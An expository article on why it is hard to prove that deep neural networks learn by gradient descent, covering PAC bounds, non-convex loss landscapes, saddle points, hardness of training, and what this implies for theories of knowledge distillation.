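# Why it is hard to prove that deep neural networks can learn, and what this means for explaining distillation

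## What would have to be proved to show that a deep network can learn a task?

Deep learning trains neural networks with many layers. Current systems for recognising images, translating text and generating language rely on it, yet nobody has a general proof that the training works. For simpler methods, such as logistic regression, mathematicians can say in advance how many examples and how much computing time will suffice for a given accuracy. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) describes how classical theory gave such guarantees for simple models, and how deep networks then turned out to learn better than it can guarantee or explain.

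The missing proof also limits how well anyone can explain knowledge distillation, in which engineers train a small network on the outputs of a larger one instead of on the original labels. Small networks often learn faster this way, and sometimes end up more accurate. A general explanation would have to show that a network trained on these outputs ends up more accurate, or learns faster, than one trained on the labels, and that requires a theory of where training ends.

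### Training a network

In supervised learning, an engineer has a set of examples and wants a program that labels new inputs correctly. Each example pairs an input x with a label y, such as a photograph with the word "dog". A neural network is a function f(x; w) with adjustable numbers w, called weights. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, adds a constant to each result and applies a simple nonlinear operation, such as replacing negative numbers with zero. The output of one layer is the input of the next. Once the engineer has fixed the number and size of the layers, the weights alone determine which function the network computes.

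A loss function ℓ scores each prediction, with a higher score for a worse one. The training loss is the average over the n training examples:

L̂(w) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ; w), yᵢ)

The population loss L(w) is the expected loss on a fresh example from the same distribution. The engineer wants a low population loss but can minimise only the training loss.

Gradient descent does this in small steps. It starts from random weights, computes the gradient (the direction in which the loss rises fastest) and moves the weights a little the opposite way:

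w ← w − η∇L̂(w)

The learning rate η sets the size of the step. Stochastic gradient descent, the usual variant, estimates the gradient from one example or a small batch, so each step takes much less computation. Simon and colleagues point out that researchers can record every weight, gradient and loss in this process. But it is hard to predict how so many interacting parts will behave.

### What counts as learning

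Valiant (1984), in *A Theory of the Learnable*, treated learning as a computational problem. He asked which concepts a machine can learn from examples in a polynomial number of steps, meaning that the number grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. His definition of success is now called probably approximately correct (PAC) learning. Servedio (2025), in *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory*, gives its modern form.

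An unknown distribution D produces inputs. An unknown target function f, which belongs to a known class of functions, labels them. The learner receives n labelled examples and outputs a hypothesis h, its guess at f. The accuracy parameter ε is the largest share of fresh inputs on which h may disagree with f. The confidence parameter δ is the largest probability with which the learner may miss that accuracy. So the learner succeeds if, with probability at least 1 − δ,

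Pr[h(x) ≠ f(x)] ≤ ε for x drawn from D.

Both allowances are necessary. A learner can't count on being exactly right, because rare inputs may never appear among the examples, and it can't succeed every time, because a sample may happen to be unrepresentative. The chance of success is easy to raise, though. An engineer whose algorithm succeeds only one time in a hundred can run it repeatedly on new samples, test each result on a few more examples and keep the best. As Servedio notes, the number of runs grows only with the logarithm of 1/δ.

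A class of functions is efficiently learnable if some algorithm meets the standard using a number of examples and a running time that are both polynomial in the size of the input, 1/ε and 1/δ. The definition limits the two separately because a class may be learnable from few examples even though no fast algorithm can learn it.

The promise that f comes from a known class also matters, because if every labelling were equally possible, the training labels would carry no information about the labels of other inputs. So nobody can prove that a deep network learns every possible task. A proof has to specify a family of tasks, an architecture, a way of choosing the initial weights and a training rule. It has to show that, after polynomially many steps on polynomially many examples, the error on fresh inputs is at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ.

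### How many examples are enough

For the number of examples, a short argument goes a long way. Suppose the learner picks from a finite set H of hypotheses and always finds one that fits every training example. Take a bad hypothesis, one with error above ε. The probability that it fits one random example is below 1 − ε, so the probability that it fits all n is below (1 − ε)ⁿ, which is at most e^(−εn). H contains at most |H| bad hypotheses, so the probability that even one of them fits the whole sample is below |H|e^(−εn). This is at most δ as soon as

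n ≥ (ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / ε.

Every network on a real computer belongs to a finite class, because the computer stores each weight in a fixed number of bits. A small network with 1,000 weights of 16 bits each has 2^16,000 possible weight settings, so ln|H| is at most 16,000 × ln 2, or about 11,090. With ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, the bound is (11,090 + 4.6)/0.05, or about 222,000 examples. With that many examples, there is a 99% probability that every weight setting that fits all the training labels will err on at most 5% of fresh inputs.

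The number of training examples required grows in proportion to the number of weights, at roughly 222 examples per weight. This growth is polynomial, so data suffice in principle. But many networks have more weights than training examples, and the bound is useless for them. *Error Analysis of Deep Learning* (Jiao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reviews alternatives that limit the size of the weights instead of their number, some of which hold for networks of any width.

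The argument assumed that the learner finds a hypothesis that fits the examples. Trying every setting of the weights would find one if it exists, but there are 2^16,000 settings, a number with more than 4,800 digits. Servedio makes the same point about a far richer class, all Boolean circuits of polynomial size. Polynomially many examples are enough to learn it, and the hard part is finding a circuit that fits them. So the open question for a network is whether gradient descent, or any other fast procedure, can find weights that fit.

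Parity functions are a useful test case. A parity function depends on a hidden subset of the input bits. Its value is 1 if an odd number of those bits are 1, and 0 otherwise. If the hidden subset is bits 1, 3 and 4, the input 10110 has three ones in the subset and gets the label 1, while 10010 has two and gets the label 0. Over 100 bits there are 2^100 parity functions, one for each subset, and the formula above gives about 1,480 examples at the same ε and δ. A parity is sparse if its subset is small. If the learner knows that the subset has exactly three bits, only 161,700 candidates remain and 332 examples are enough.

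Finding the subset is also fast if every label is correct. Each example gives a linear equation modulo 2, and Gaussian elimination solves the system in polynomial time. So parities are efficiently learnable, and a network of modest size can represent any of them. But gradient descent with gradients of limited precision provably fails to find parities over large subsets. Showing that there is enough data, that a fast algorithm exists and that the network is big enough therefore does not prove that the network will learn the task by training.

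### Where a trained model's error comes from

Bottou and Bousquet, in *The Tradeoffs of Large Scale Learning*, split the error of a trained model in a way that shows where the proof gets stuck. They start from the excess loss, the amount by which the model's population loss exceeds that of the best possible predictor, and divide it into three parts:

- approximation error, the excess that remains even at the best setting of the weights, because the network cannot represent the ideal predictor exactly
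- estimation error, which arises because the engineer minimises the loss on a finite sample instead of the population loss
- optimisation error, the gap between the loss that training reaches and the lowest loss the network could reach.

The usual way to bound the last two takes one line of algebra. Write ŵ for the weights that training returns and w* for the weights with the lowest population loss. Then

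L(ŵ) − L(w*) = [L(ŵ) − L̂(ŵ)] + [L̂(ŵ) − L̂(w*)] + [L̂(w*) − L(w*)].

Each outer bracket is the difference between the training loss and the population loss at the same weights. Statistical theory shows that both are small given enough examples, because the two losses are then close at every setting of the weights simultaneously. The middle bracket is the training loss at the weights gradient descent found minus the training loss at w*, and no amount of data makes it small. The standard proof assumes that training has come within some tolerance ρ of the lowest possible training loss. If so, the middle bracket is at most ρ and the proof is complete.

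Bottou and Bousquet treat ρ as something the engineer chooses by running the optimiser for a longer or shorter time. Reducing ρ far below the estimation error is wasted effort, because the estimation error remains. They show that stochastic gradient descent, though a crude optimiser, gives the best predictions for a fixed amount of computing on large datasets. However, their analysis of algorithms covers convex losses, where a longer run does reduce ρ.

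Many theorists set the optimisation error to zero for deep networks. Jiao and colleagues describe a large body of work that studies the networks with the lowest training loss "without specifying how they are computed". These results are correct, but they concern a network that training may never produce. They also warn that reaching a stationary point, where the gradient is zero, does not by itself bound the distance to the lowest loss.

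### Logistic regression, where the proof goes through

Logistic regression needs no such assumption. It is in effect a network with no hidden layers: it computes a weighted sum w·x of the inputs and predicts the label +1 or −1 according to the sign. The loss on one example is

ℓ = log₂(1 + e^(−y w·x)),

which is close to zero when the sum has the right sign and is large. The lecture notes *Crash course on learning theory, part 1* (2015) explain why anyone would use this formula instead of counting mistakes. Minimising the number of mistakes of a linear classifier is computationally hard in general. The logistic loss is at least 1 on every mistake and never negative, so a low average loss guarantees few mistakes, and it is convex.

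A convex function never rises above the straight line between two points on its graph. Equivalently, the graph never dips below any of its tangents. For the training loss this means that, at any weights w and with w° as the best weights,

L̂(w) − L̂(w°) ≤ ∇L̂(w)·(w − w°).

If the gradient at w is zero, the right-hand side is zero and no other weights do better. If the gradient is small and the weights stay within a bounded region, the optimisation error is small too. An engineer can therefore calculate an upper bound on this error by measuring the gradient at the end of training.

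Approximation error is zero if the log-odds of the label are a weighted sum of the inputs; otherwise the guarantee is relative to the best linear model. Estimation error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n when inputs and weights have bounded length, regardless of the number of input features. Bottou and Bousquet calculate that, given some curvature around the minimum, gradient descent needs a number of steps proportional to log(1/ρ), while stochastic gradient descent needs a number proportional to 1/ρ but processes only one example per step.

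One theorem in *Crash course on learning theory, part 1* covers both estimation and optimisation. Suppose the weights have length at most R and the gradient on any one example has length at most G. Then a single pass of stochastic gradient descent through n examples ends, on average, within RG√(2/n) of the best linear model's population loss. For inputs of length at most 1, G is 1/ln 2, or about 1.44. With R = 10, an excess loss of 0.05 takes about 167,000 examples and one small update for each. This is close to the 222,000 for the small network only by coincidence, because the two bounds limit different quantities. The theorem also gives a training procedure and its running time, whereas for the network we could only hope that some procedure exists.

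### Why distillation needs a learnability result

*Towards a theory of model distillation* (Boix-Adserà, 2024) defines distillation as replacing a complicated model with a simpler one that approximates it well. In the common form, engineers train a large network, the teacher, on labelled data. They then train a smaller network, the student, to match the teacher's outputs, often on the same training inputs, as in *Solvable Model for Inheriting the Regularization through Knowledge Distillation* (2020). A hard label names one class, while a soft label gives the teacher's probability for each class. For a photograph of a wolf, the soft label might be 0.80 for wolf, 0.19 for dog and 0.01 for cat.

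Xie, Schmidt and Duchi (2026), in *Two Mathematical Models of Knowledge Distillation*, write the student's loss on an example as a mixture,

ξ · ℓ(teacher's output, student's output) + (1 − ξ) · ℓ(true label, student's output),

with ξ between 0 and 1. Setting ξ = 0 gives ordinary training and ξ = 1 gives pure distillation.

Phuong and Lampert (2021), in *Towards Understanding Knowledge Distillation*, noted that classifiers had been observed to learn much faster and more reliably from soft labels than from true labels, and that no satisfactory theory explained this. *On information captured by neural networks* (2023) points out that the gain is odd because the teacher has usually trained on the same dataset as the student. In that case, the soft labels can be computed from data that the student's trainer already has. A learner with unlimited computing time could build its own teacher from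 that data, so the soft labels would not help it. Any benefit must come from how a particular, limited training procedure uses them.

How much a teacher can help a student learn a parity depends on what the student receives. A teacher that has learned a parity perfectly outputs only the probabilities 0 and 1, so its soft labels are the same as the hard ones and distilling from them gives the student no extra information. In PAC-distillation, Boix-Adserà's formal version of the problem, the learner receives the entire source model, including its weights, along with unlabelled examples. Such a learner could evaluate a 100-bit parity model on the 100 inputs that contain a single 1, and the outputs would reveal which bits are in the hidden subset. Anything PAC-learnable is also PAC-distillable, because the learner can use the model to label the examples and ignore the rest of it. Boix-Adserà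 is interested in the cases where distillation takes fewer examples or less time than learning from labelled examples.

Now take the claim that distillation improves generalisation. It concerns one student architecture after two training runs, and it asserts that

L(w_soft) < L(w_hard),

where w_soft and w_hard are the weights at the end of each run and L is the population loss on true labels in both cases. The architecture is the same, so the approximation error is the same and cancels. The difference has to lie in the estimation error, the optimisation error or both. Xie and colleagues find the literature divided along roughly these lines, with some researchers crediting better generalisation and others the effect of soft labels on the course of optimisation.

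To prove that distillation gives a student a lower loss than ordinary training with the same data and time, one needs both an upper bound on the distilled student's loss and a lower bound on the loss from ordinary training. An upper bound of 0.10 for the distilled student is not enough on its own, because training on the true labels might reach 0.05. Existing theory gives neither bound for deep networks in general. One could try to compare the two runs step by step without computing either final loss, but that still requires following gradient descent on two different non-convex losses. *On the Generalization of Knowledge Distillation* (2026) makes the related objection that existing theory is fragmented and has no unified guarantee covering teacher and student as coupled training processes.

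Ignoring the optimisation error is a poor option when explaining distillation. *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* (Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues, 2021) found that students often differ substantially from their teachers even when they have the capacity to match them perfectly, and identified difficulties in optimisation as a key reason.

Training on hard labels can be compared with training on soft labels when the loss is convex. Xie and colleagues study generalised linear models, a family that includes logistic regression, with a teacher that uses all the input features and a student that uses only some of them. They prove that stochastic gradient descent reaches the same student weights with either kind of label, but with less random error when the labels are soft. Suppose the true probability of the label 1 for some input is 0.7, the teacher outputs exactly that, and the student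 currently outputs 0.6. The hard label is 1 in 70% of cases and 0 in the rest, so its squared distance from the student's output averages 0.22. The soft label's squared distance is 0.01. The difference of 0.21 is the variance of the hard label, which adds noise to the gradient. Xie and colleagues can isolate that effect because convexity determines where both training runs end. No comparably general theorem establishes where training ends for a student with hidden layers.

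## What does non-convex training take away from the proof?

The guarantee that a small final gradient means a small optimisation error in logistic regression relies on convexity. A network with hidden layers has a non-convex loss, so gradient descent may stall at a point where the loss is not the lowest possible.

Hidden neurons are enough to make the loss non-convex. Suppose that at a network's best weights, two hidden neurons compute different functions. Swapping all of the two neurons' weights leaves the network's output and loss unchanged. If the loss were convex, the point halfway between the original and swapped weights would have the same loss. But at that point both neurons have the same averaged weights, so the network acts as if it had one fewer hidden neuron and usually has a higher loss.

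### What gradient descent still guarantees

One guarantee remains, and it needs only a smooth loss. Suppose that moving the weights by a distance d changes the gradient by at most βd, for some constant β. The gradient predicts that a step will lower the training loss by η‖∇L̂(w)‖². With a learning rate of η = 1/β, curvature can cancel at most half of that, so each step lowers the loss by at least ‖∇L̂(w)‖²/(2β). The loss can't fall below its lowest value, L̂*, so the drops over T steps add up to at most L̂(w₀) − L̂*, where w₀ are the starting weights. The smallest gradient met along the way therefore satisfies

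min ‖∇L̂(wₜ)‖² ≤ 2β(L̂(w₀) − L̂*)/T.

If β = 1 and the starting loss is 1 above the lowest, 2/0.01² = 20,000 steps are enough to reach a gradient norm of 0.01. The number of weights does not appear in the bound. In *On Nonconvex Optimization for Machine Learning*, Jin, Netrapalli and colleagues (2019) stress how much this matters for models with millions of weights. They also note that the bound covers the step with the smallest gradient norm, which may not be the last, though an engineer can find that step by recording the norm.

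The bound does not apply to the loss at that step. On a convex loss, a gradient norm of 0.01 at a distance of at most 10 from the best weights limits the optimisation error to 0.1. On a non-convex loss, the same gradient norm is compatible with almost any loss up to the starting value. So the 20,000 steps do not guarantee the tolerance ρ on the training loss that the standard proof needs. They also do not show whether a student trained on soft labels is better than one trained on hard labels, since both may end with a gradient norm below 0.01 and either could have the lower loss.

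Optimisation theorists settled for proving that an algorithm reaches a point with a small gradient because finding the global minimum of an arbitrary non-convex function is NP-hard. Jin and colleagues point out that even deciding whether a point of zero gradient is a local minimum is NP-hard in general.

### Two losses worked by hand

The smallest network with a hidden layer has one input, one hidden neuron and one output, with no nonlinear operation in between. It multiplies its input by a weight a and then by a weight b. If the only training example has input 1 and label 1, half the squared error is

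½(ab − 1)².

The loss is zero at (1, 1) and (−1, −1) but ½ at (0, 0), the point halfway between them, so the loss is non-convex. Its gradient, ((ab − 1)b, (ab − 1)a), is zero only when ab = 1, where the loss is zero, or when a = b = 0.

The origin is a saddle point, a point of zero gradient that is neither a local minimum nor a local maximum. With a = b = s, the loss is ½ − s² + ½s⁴, which falls as s moves away from zero. With a = s and b = −s, it is ½ + s² + ½s⁴, which rises. Gradient descent that starts on the line a = −b converges to the origin, but a random start has zero probability of landing on that line.

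Points near the saddle show how weak the stationary-point guarantee is. At a = b = 0.005, the gradient norm is about 0.007, already below the target of 0.01, and the loss is 0.499975. Training has achieved almost nothing by then, but it soon moves away from the saddle. Along a = b = s, each step multiplies s by roughly 1 + η. With η = 0.01, going from s = 0.001 to s = 0.5 takes about 640 steps. Starting ten times closer to the saddle, at s = 0.0001, adds only about 230 steps.

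A second hidden layer adds a third weight and changes the loss to

½(abc − 1)².

Now the gradient is zero wherever abc = 1 and wherever at least two of the three weights are zero. At the origin, every second derivative is also zero, because the loss nearby is ½ − abc plus a much smaller term. Changing only one or two weights from there leaves the product at zero, so all three must change to lower the loss. If a = b = c = s for a small positive s, the loss drops by about s³ instead of s².

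Each step now adds about ηs² to s, so progress is far slower while s is small. With the same learning rate, going from 0.001 to 0.5 takes about 100,000 steps, and starting from 0.0001 takes about a million. If s is the starting value, the escape time grows in proportion to 1/s at this saddle, compared with the logarithm of 1/s at the first. Both losses have the same lowest value, and neither has a spurious local minimum, which is a point with lower loss than all its neighbours but higher loss than the global minimum.

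### When training can leave a saddle quickly

Which guarantees apply depends on whether the saddle at the origin is strict. A saddle is strict if the matrix of second derivatives (the Hessian) has a negative eigenvalue, meaning that the loss curves downward in at least one direction. The origin is a strict saddle of ½(ab − 1)², where the Hessian has eigenvalues 1 and −1, but not of ½(abc − 1)², where the Hessian is zero.

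Plain gradient descent from a random start avoids strict saddles with probability one in the long run. *Gradient Descent Can Take Exponential Time to Escape Saddle Points* (2017) proves that on some losses this takes exponential time. Adding a little random noise whenever the gradient is small fixes the problem. The noise almost always has some component in the downhill direction, and gradient descent then amplifies that component step by step, as it did with s in the first example.

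Jin, Ge and colleagues (2017), in *How to Escape Saddle Points Efficiently*, proved that this perturbed gradient descent needs more steps than plain gradient descent needs to reach a small gradient, but only by a factor that grows as a power of the logarithm of the number of weights. At the point it reaches, the gradient norm is at most ε and no direction has a curvature below −√(κε), where κ limits how fast the second derivatives change. With κ = 1 and ε = 0.01, the curvature limit is −0.1. The origin of ½(ab − 1)² has a curvature of −1 in one direction, so the algorithm will leave it. The origin of ½(abc − 1)² meets both conditions, although its loss is ½ and the lowest loss is zero.

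In a 2019 paper, Jin and colleagues later extended the result to stochastic gradient descent, where the number of steps grows as 1/ε⁴ instead of 1/ε². If the gradient on a single example can change abruptly as the weights move, their bound is also multiplied by the number of weights. The result also assumes smoothness, but a deep network's layers multiply one another, so no single β holds for every setting of the weights. *Efficiently Escaping Saddle Points under Generalized Smoothness via Self-Bounding Regularity* (2025) relaxes this assumption by using constants that depend on the loss at the starting weights.

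These theorems would repair the standard proof for any loss that has no spurious local minima and only strict saddles, provided both conditions hold in a suitable quantitative form. Perturbed gradient descent would then come close to the lowest loss in polynomial time. Jin, Ge and colleagues used this argument for matrix factorisation, which is non-convex for the same reason as ½(ab − 1)². The losses of deep networks generally fail at least one of the conditions.

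### Local minima in linear and ReLU networks

A deep linear network has several layers of weights and no nonlinear operations, so the two losses worked out by hand are its smallest cases. *Deep Learning without Poor Local Minima* (Kawaguchi, 2016) proves that, for any depth and widths, every local minimum of such a network's squared loss is global and every other point of zero gradient is a saddle. The proof requires mild conditions on the data, including that the outputs have no more dimensions than the inputs and that certain matrices computed from the data have full rank.

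All the saddles are strict when the network has one hidden layer, but some are not when it has two or more, just as in the step from two weights to three. Kawaguchi left open how to deal with the non-strict saddles efficiently.

However, a deep linear network can only compute linear functions, which ordinary regression can also fit. Kawaguchi extended his theorem to networks with ReLUs, which replace negative numbers with zero, but only by assuming that each path through the network is on at random, independently of the input and the weights. In an actual ReLU network, the input and the weights determine which paths are on.

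ReLU networks have spurious local minima even under very favourable conditions. *Spurious Local Minima are Common in Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks* (Safran and Shamir, 2017) studies a network that sums the outputs of k ReLU neurons. Another network of the same form and size, whose weight vectors are orthogonal and have length 1, generates the labels. The inputs are Gaussian, and gradient descent runs on the population loss rather than on a finite sample. Because the network can also represent the target exactly, approximation and estimation error are both zero, and any loss left after training is optimisation error.

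Safran and Shamir proved that spurious local minima exist for every k from 6 to 20. They could not find these points with a formula, so they ran gradient descent until the gradient was almost zero and looked for points where the loss was clearly above zero and curved upward in every direction. A Taylor expansion shows that the loss is higher everywhere on a small sphere around such a point than at the point itself, so there must be a local minimum inside the sphere. A computer checked the conditions with guaranteed numerical precision, so rounding errors could not invalidate the proof. In high dimensions, the result holds for nearly all targets of these sizes, because random weight vectors are almost at right angles to each other.

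Gradient descent also ends up at these minima in practice. Safran and Shamir ran it 1,000 times from random starts for each network size, and the share of runs that got stuck rose with size. They found no spurious minima in networks with fewer than six neurons.

The experiment is also an idealised case of distillation. The student has the same architecture as its teacher and receives unlimited noiseless outputs from it, yet training can still fail to match them. This failure could explain why Stanton and colleagues observed students that differed from their teachers despite having enough capacity. But their students were much larger, and a result for 20 neurons does not establish that the cause was the same.

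Extra neurons help a great deal. In Safran and Shamir's runs, a learner with one more neuron than the target got stuck much less often, and one with two more never did, at sizes up to 20. But they also proved that spurious minima can remain with one extra neuron, for example when nine neurons learn a target made of eight. *Annihilation of Spurious Minima in Two-Layer ReLU Networks* (2022) proves that adding one or two neurons turns several infinite families of spurious minima into saddles, which explains part of the improvement. The strongest theorems of this kind concern networks far wider than the task requires.

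A weaker guarantee holds for a much broader range of networks. Shamir (2018), in *Are ResNets Provably Better than Linear Predictors?*, proved one for residual networks, in which a block of layers adds its output to its input instead of replacing it. When a residual block of any depth is followed by a linear output layer, no local minimum has a higher loss than the best linear predictor. The result mainly requires that the block ends in a trainable linear map and that the loss is smooth and convex in the network's prediction.

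The proof recovers part of the convexity argument used for logistic regression. Shamir replaced the displacement from the best weights with a different direction, and showed that the inner product of the gradient with this direction is at least the amount by which the network's loss exceeds that of a given linear predictor. So the gradient cannot be zero while the network is worse than the linear predictor. The construction fails when the output weights are all zero, but he showed that in that case the loss either has a non-zero gradient or curves downward.

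This result limits the loss at any local minimum, but only to what an engineer could already guarantee by training a linear model. It also doesn't show that training reaches a local minimum, since the weights may grow without limit. Shamir proved that stochastic gradient descent does at least about as well as the best linear predictor, but only for a slightly modified architecture.

### No bad local minima, but hard targets

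Furman, Wäldchen and colleagues (2026) tested whether learning is easy whenever spurious local minima are absent, as results like Kawaguchi's might suggest. Their paper, *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness*, uses a model that can represent hard functions but is simple enough for exact proofs.

The model is a tree tensor network. Each node receives vectors from the nodes below it, multiplies their entries together, and adds up the products, weighted by trainable coefficients. The result is linear in each incoming vector but not in all of them together, just as xy is linear in x and in y but not in both at once. If every node has a single input, the tree is a chain and the model is a deep linear network.

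With branches, the model can compute logic. If the vector (1, 0) represents the bit 0 and (0, 1) represents the bit 1, a node with two inputs can work as any logic gate on two bits, using eight coefficients that are each 0 or 1. A tree of n − 1 exclusive-or gates outputs the parity of n bits, and other choices of gates give the parity of any subset. Tree tensor networks of polynomial size can therefore represent every parity function and evaluate it quickly. But gradient descent with gradients of limited precision cannot learn the class of parities in polynomial time, so these networks can represent some targets that it cannot learn in that time. The same argument applies to ReLU networks.

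Furman and colleagues ruled out one obvious explanation, spurious local minima, when the weights are minimum-norm, meaning that no other weights that compute the same function have a smaller sum of squares. For the product ab = 1, the setting (1, 1) is minimum-norm, with a sum of squares of 2, but (10, 0.1) is not, because its sum is 100.01. They proved that every minimum-norm local minimum is a global minimum with zero loss, for every target the network can represent, including parities. They had AI models write a version of the proof that the proof assistant Lean could check, and reviewed the formal statement themselves.

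The condition is not entirely artificial, because training can preserve it. In the two-weight example, a² − b² stays constant if gradient descent takes infinitely small steps, so weights that start with a² = b² remain minimum-norm throughout training. Furman and colleagues proved the corresponding result for all tree tensor networks. They also proved that penalising large weights, a common practice, shrinks any departure from the condition exponentially fast.

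The theorem's proof also shows where the difficulty may lie. At any point of zero gradient that isn't a global minimum, some connected group of nodes is using only part of its capacity. If the group has N nodes, we can change each by a small amount t, in unused directions chosen so that a changed node has no effect unless all its neighbours in the group change too. Changing only some of the nodes then has no effect, and changing all of them alters the network's output by an amount proportional to tᴺ. With the right choice of directions, this lowers the loss, so the point cannot be a local minimum. But the drop is also proportional to tᴺ, which is tiny when N is large. The origin of ½(abc − 1)² is an example with N = 3.

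Furman and colleagues worked this out for the parity of all n bits, where n is a power of two and at least 4. They considered the point where every coefficient is ½, a saddle at which the network gives both possible answers a value of ½ for every input. For the output to depend on the parity, the n/2 nodes that read the input and the root node must all change at once. Near the saddle, the loss therefore falls by at most a constant times the distance to the power n/2 + 1.

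In their terminology, the saddle has order at least n/2, which is 32 for 64 bits. For comparison, the origin of ½(ab − 1)² has order 1 and that of ½(abc − 1)² has order 2. Halving the distance from a strict saddle divides the possible drop in loss by about 4, but here it divides the bound on that drop by 2³³, or about 8.6 billion. If the loss along the escape route fell exactly as the 33rd power of the distance, starting ten times closer would lengthen the escape by a factor of 10³¹. Furman and colleagues conjecture that the true order is n − 2, and have checked this numerically for 4 and 8 bits.

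This saddle is provably flat, but the idea that it helps make parities hard to learn is still a hypothesis. Nobody has shown that training from a typical starting point comes near the saddle, or that every route past it is slow. The saddle calculation also covers only one fixed parity, whereas the hardness theorem is about the whole class of parities over unknown subsets. And stochastic gradient descent is noisy, so a flat saddle may delay it only if the noise is also unlikely to move it onto a downhill path.

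Noise helps much less at a spurious minimum, where the weights have to climb over a barrier to escape. In a simplified model of the noise, Furman and colleagues put the expected escape time at roughly e^(Δ/ν), where Δ is the height of the barrier and ν is the strength of the noise. Raising Δ/ν from 10 to 20 multiplies the time by about 22,000. Training therefore benefits from a loss surface without such barriers, even if flat saddles remain.

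The theorem covers only the population loss with squared error, for targets the network can represent exactly. It fails without the minimum-norm condition, and Furman and colleagues give an explicit spurious minimum for a tree with three branches. They prove that even then, every non-optimal point has a path to a lower loss along which the loss never increases, although the path may first cross a long stretch where the loss is constant. Spurious minima can also appear if the network cannot represent the target exactly or contains a loop. The theorem does not cover ordinary ReLU networks.

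Non-convexity blocks the standard proof, but it does not by itself make learning hard. For example, ½(ab − 1)² is non-convex, yet gradient descent minimises it within a few hundred steps from almost any small random start. The absence of bad local minima does not make learning easy either, because the theorem on tree tensor networks applies to both easy and hard targets. A proof that gradient descent learns some practical task must therefore use a property of that task that parities over large hidden subsets lack.

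## Would a better training method remove the obstacle?

Gradient descent is only one way to train a network. Another method might find better weights, or ignore the network's architecture and return some other kind of predictor. Complexity theorists have proved limits on both fitting, where the learner must find weights for a given network that match a given dataset, and improper learning, where the learner may output any predictor that labels fresh inputs accurately.

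### Fitting a fixed network

In the late 1980s, Blum and Rivest proved that fitting the training data is hard even for a network of three neurons. Two hidden neurons receive the n inputs, and an output neuron receives their outputs. Each neuron outputs 1 if its weighted sum reaches a threshold and 0 otherwise. Deciding whether any weights make the network label every training example correctly is NP-complete, so no algorithm can do it in polynomial time on every dataset unless P = NP.

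The proof disguises another NP-complete problem as training data. Suppose a school wants to divide n students into two groups so that no club falls entirely within one group. Each student is one input bit, and the dataset contains:

- one example with every bit off, labelled 1
- one example per student, with only that student's bit on, labelled 0
- one example per club, with its members' bits on, labelled 1.

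Assume the output neuron computes AND, so the network outputs 1 only if both hidden neurons accept the input. (Blum and Rivest also dealt with other output neurons.) If a valid division exists, the network can fit the data. The first hidden neuron gives weight −1 to each student in the first group and weight n to all the others, with a threshold of −½. It rejects any input consisting of a single student from the first group, but accepts every club, because each club has a member outside the group. The second neuron does the same for the second group.

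Conversely, any weights that fit the data give a valid division. For each student, at least one hidden neuron must reject the student's own example, so we can assign the student to such a neuron. If all members of a club were assigned to the same neuron, each member's weight would be below its threshold. That threshold is at most zero, because the neuron accepts the example with every bit off, so the sum of the members' weights would also be below it. The neuron would therefore reject the club, contrary to the label.

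Blum and Rivest's result does not depend on unlimited precision, but later results do. In *Training Neural Networks is ∃ℝ-complete*, Abrahamsen, Kleist and Miltzow (2021) let the weights be any real numbers and proved that training is then as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution. That problem is complete for the existential theory of the reals, a class that contains NP and is probably larger. Unlike a solution to an NP problem, a real solution may have no short description that a computer can check quickly.

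Their proof used specially designed architectures. *Training Fully Connected Neural Networks is ∃ℝ-Complete* (Bertschinger, Hertrich and colleagues, 2022) extended the result to ordinary fully connected ReLU networks with one hidden layer, two inputs and two outputs.

In *Why ReLU?*, Doron-Arad and Mossel (2026) showed that training a deep ReLU network with the limited precision of a real computer is NP-complete, and so no longer belongs to the harder class. They found that training is probably harder than any problem in NP if the network uses a polynomial, such as squaring, instead of the ReLU, although this proof needs an unusual loss function.

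### A larger network can fit more easily

These results assume that the learner must use the given architecture. Livni, Shalev-Shwartz and Shamir pointed out in *On the Computational Efficiency of Training Neural Networks* (2014) that fitting the training examples becomes easy if the network has at least as many hidden neurons as examples. If a network has 1,000 hidden neurons with random weights, each of 1,000 examples produces a vector of 1,000 hidden outputs, and these vectors are usually linearly independent. Some choice of output weights then gives every example the desired label, and finding it is a convex problem.

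Such a network would fit the labels in the school dataset whether or not a valid division exists, so fitting them no longer solves the hard problem. But it would fit random labels just as easily, and Livni and colleagues accept that networks this large will overfit.

Enlarging a network less drastically can produce one that also predicts well. Allen-Zhu, Li and Liang proved in *Learning and Generalization in Overparameterized Neural Networks, Going Beyond Two Layers* that stochastic gradient descent on a wide ReLU network can learn functions computed by smaller networks with smooth activations. The NP-completeness of fitting therefore does not show that learning is hard, but it is more relevant to distillation, where engineers usually want a small student and cannot enlarge it freely.

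### Why some networks defeat every learner

A proof that improper learning is hard must rule out every predictor that a fast algorithm could produce. Servedio notes that such proofs need stronger assumptions than P ≠ NP, usually ones from cryptography.

The basic argument uses a pseudorandom function, which has a secret key. Anyone with the key can compute the function quickly, but without it, no polynomial-time algorithm can distinguish the function's outputs from coin flips. A polynomial-size Boolean circuit can compute the function, and neurons can act as logic gates, so a polynomial-size network can compute it too.

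Suppose that some efficient algorithm could learn every network of that size to within 10% error. An attacker could then test whether an unknown function is pseudorandom or truly random:

1. The attacker collects the function's outputs on many random inputs and gives these labelled examples to the learning algorithm.
2. The algorithm returns a predictor, which the attacker tries on 100 fresh inputs.
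3. If the function is pseudorandom, the predictor gets about 90 right. If it is truly random, the predictor can only guess and gets about 50 right. Its chance of getting 70 or more is about 1 in 25,000.

A pass mark of 70 would distinguish the two cases. By assumption, no efficient algorithm can do this, so the learning algorithm cannot exist. The argument uses only the accuracy of the predictor, so it applies to gradient descent, to larger networks and to methods that nobody has invented yet. The bound for finite classes implies that lack of data is not the reason for the failure either.

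Kearns and Valiant developed this connection in *Cryptographic Limitations on Learning Boolean Formulae and Finite Automata*. In public-key encryption, anyone can encrypt a message but only the holder of the private key can decrypt it. An attacker can therefore create training data by encrypting random bits, using each ciphertext as an input and the original bit as its label. A successful learner would then decrypt new messages. According to *Complexity theoretic limitations on learning DNF's* (2014), if problems such as breaking the RSA cipher are hard, then so is learning threshold circuits of constant depth, which are neural networks with threshold neurons and a fixed number of layers.

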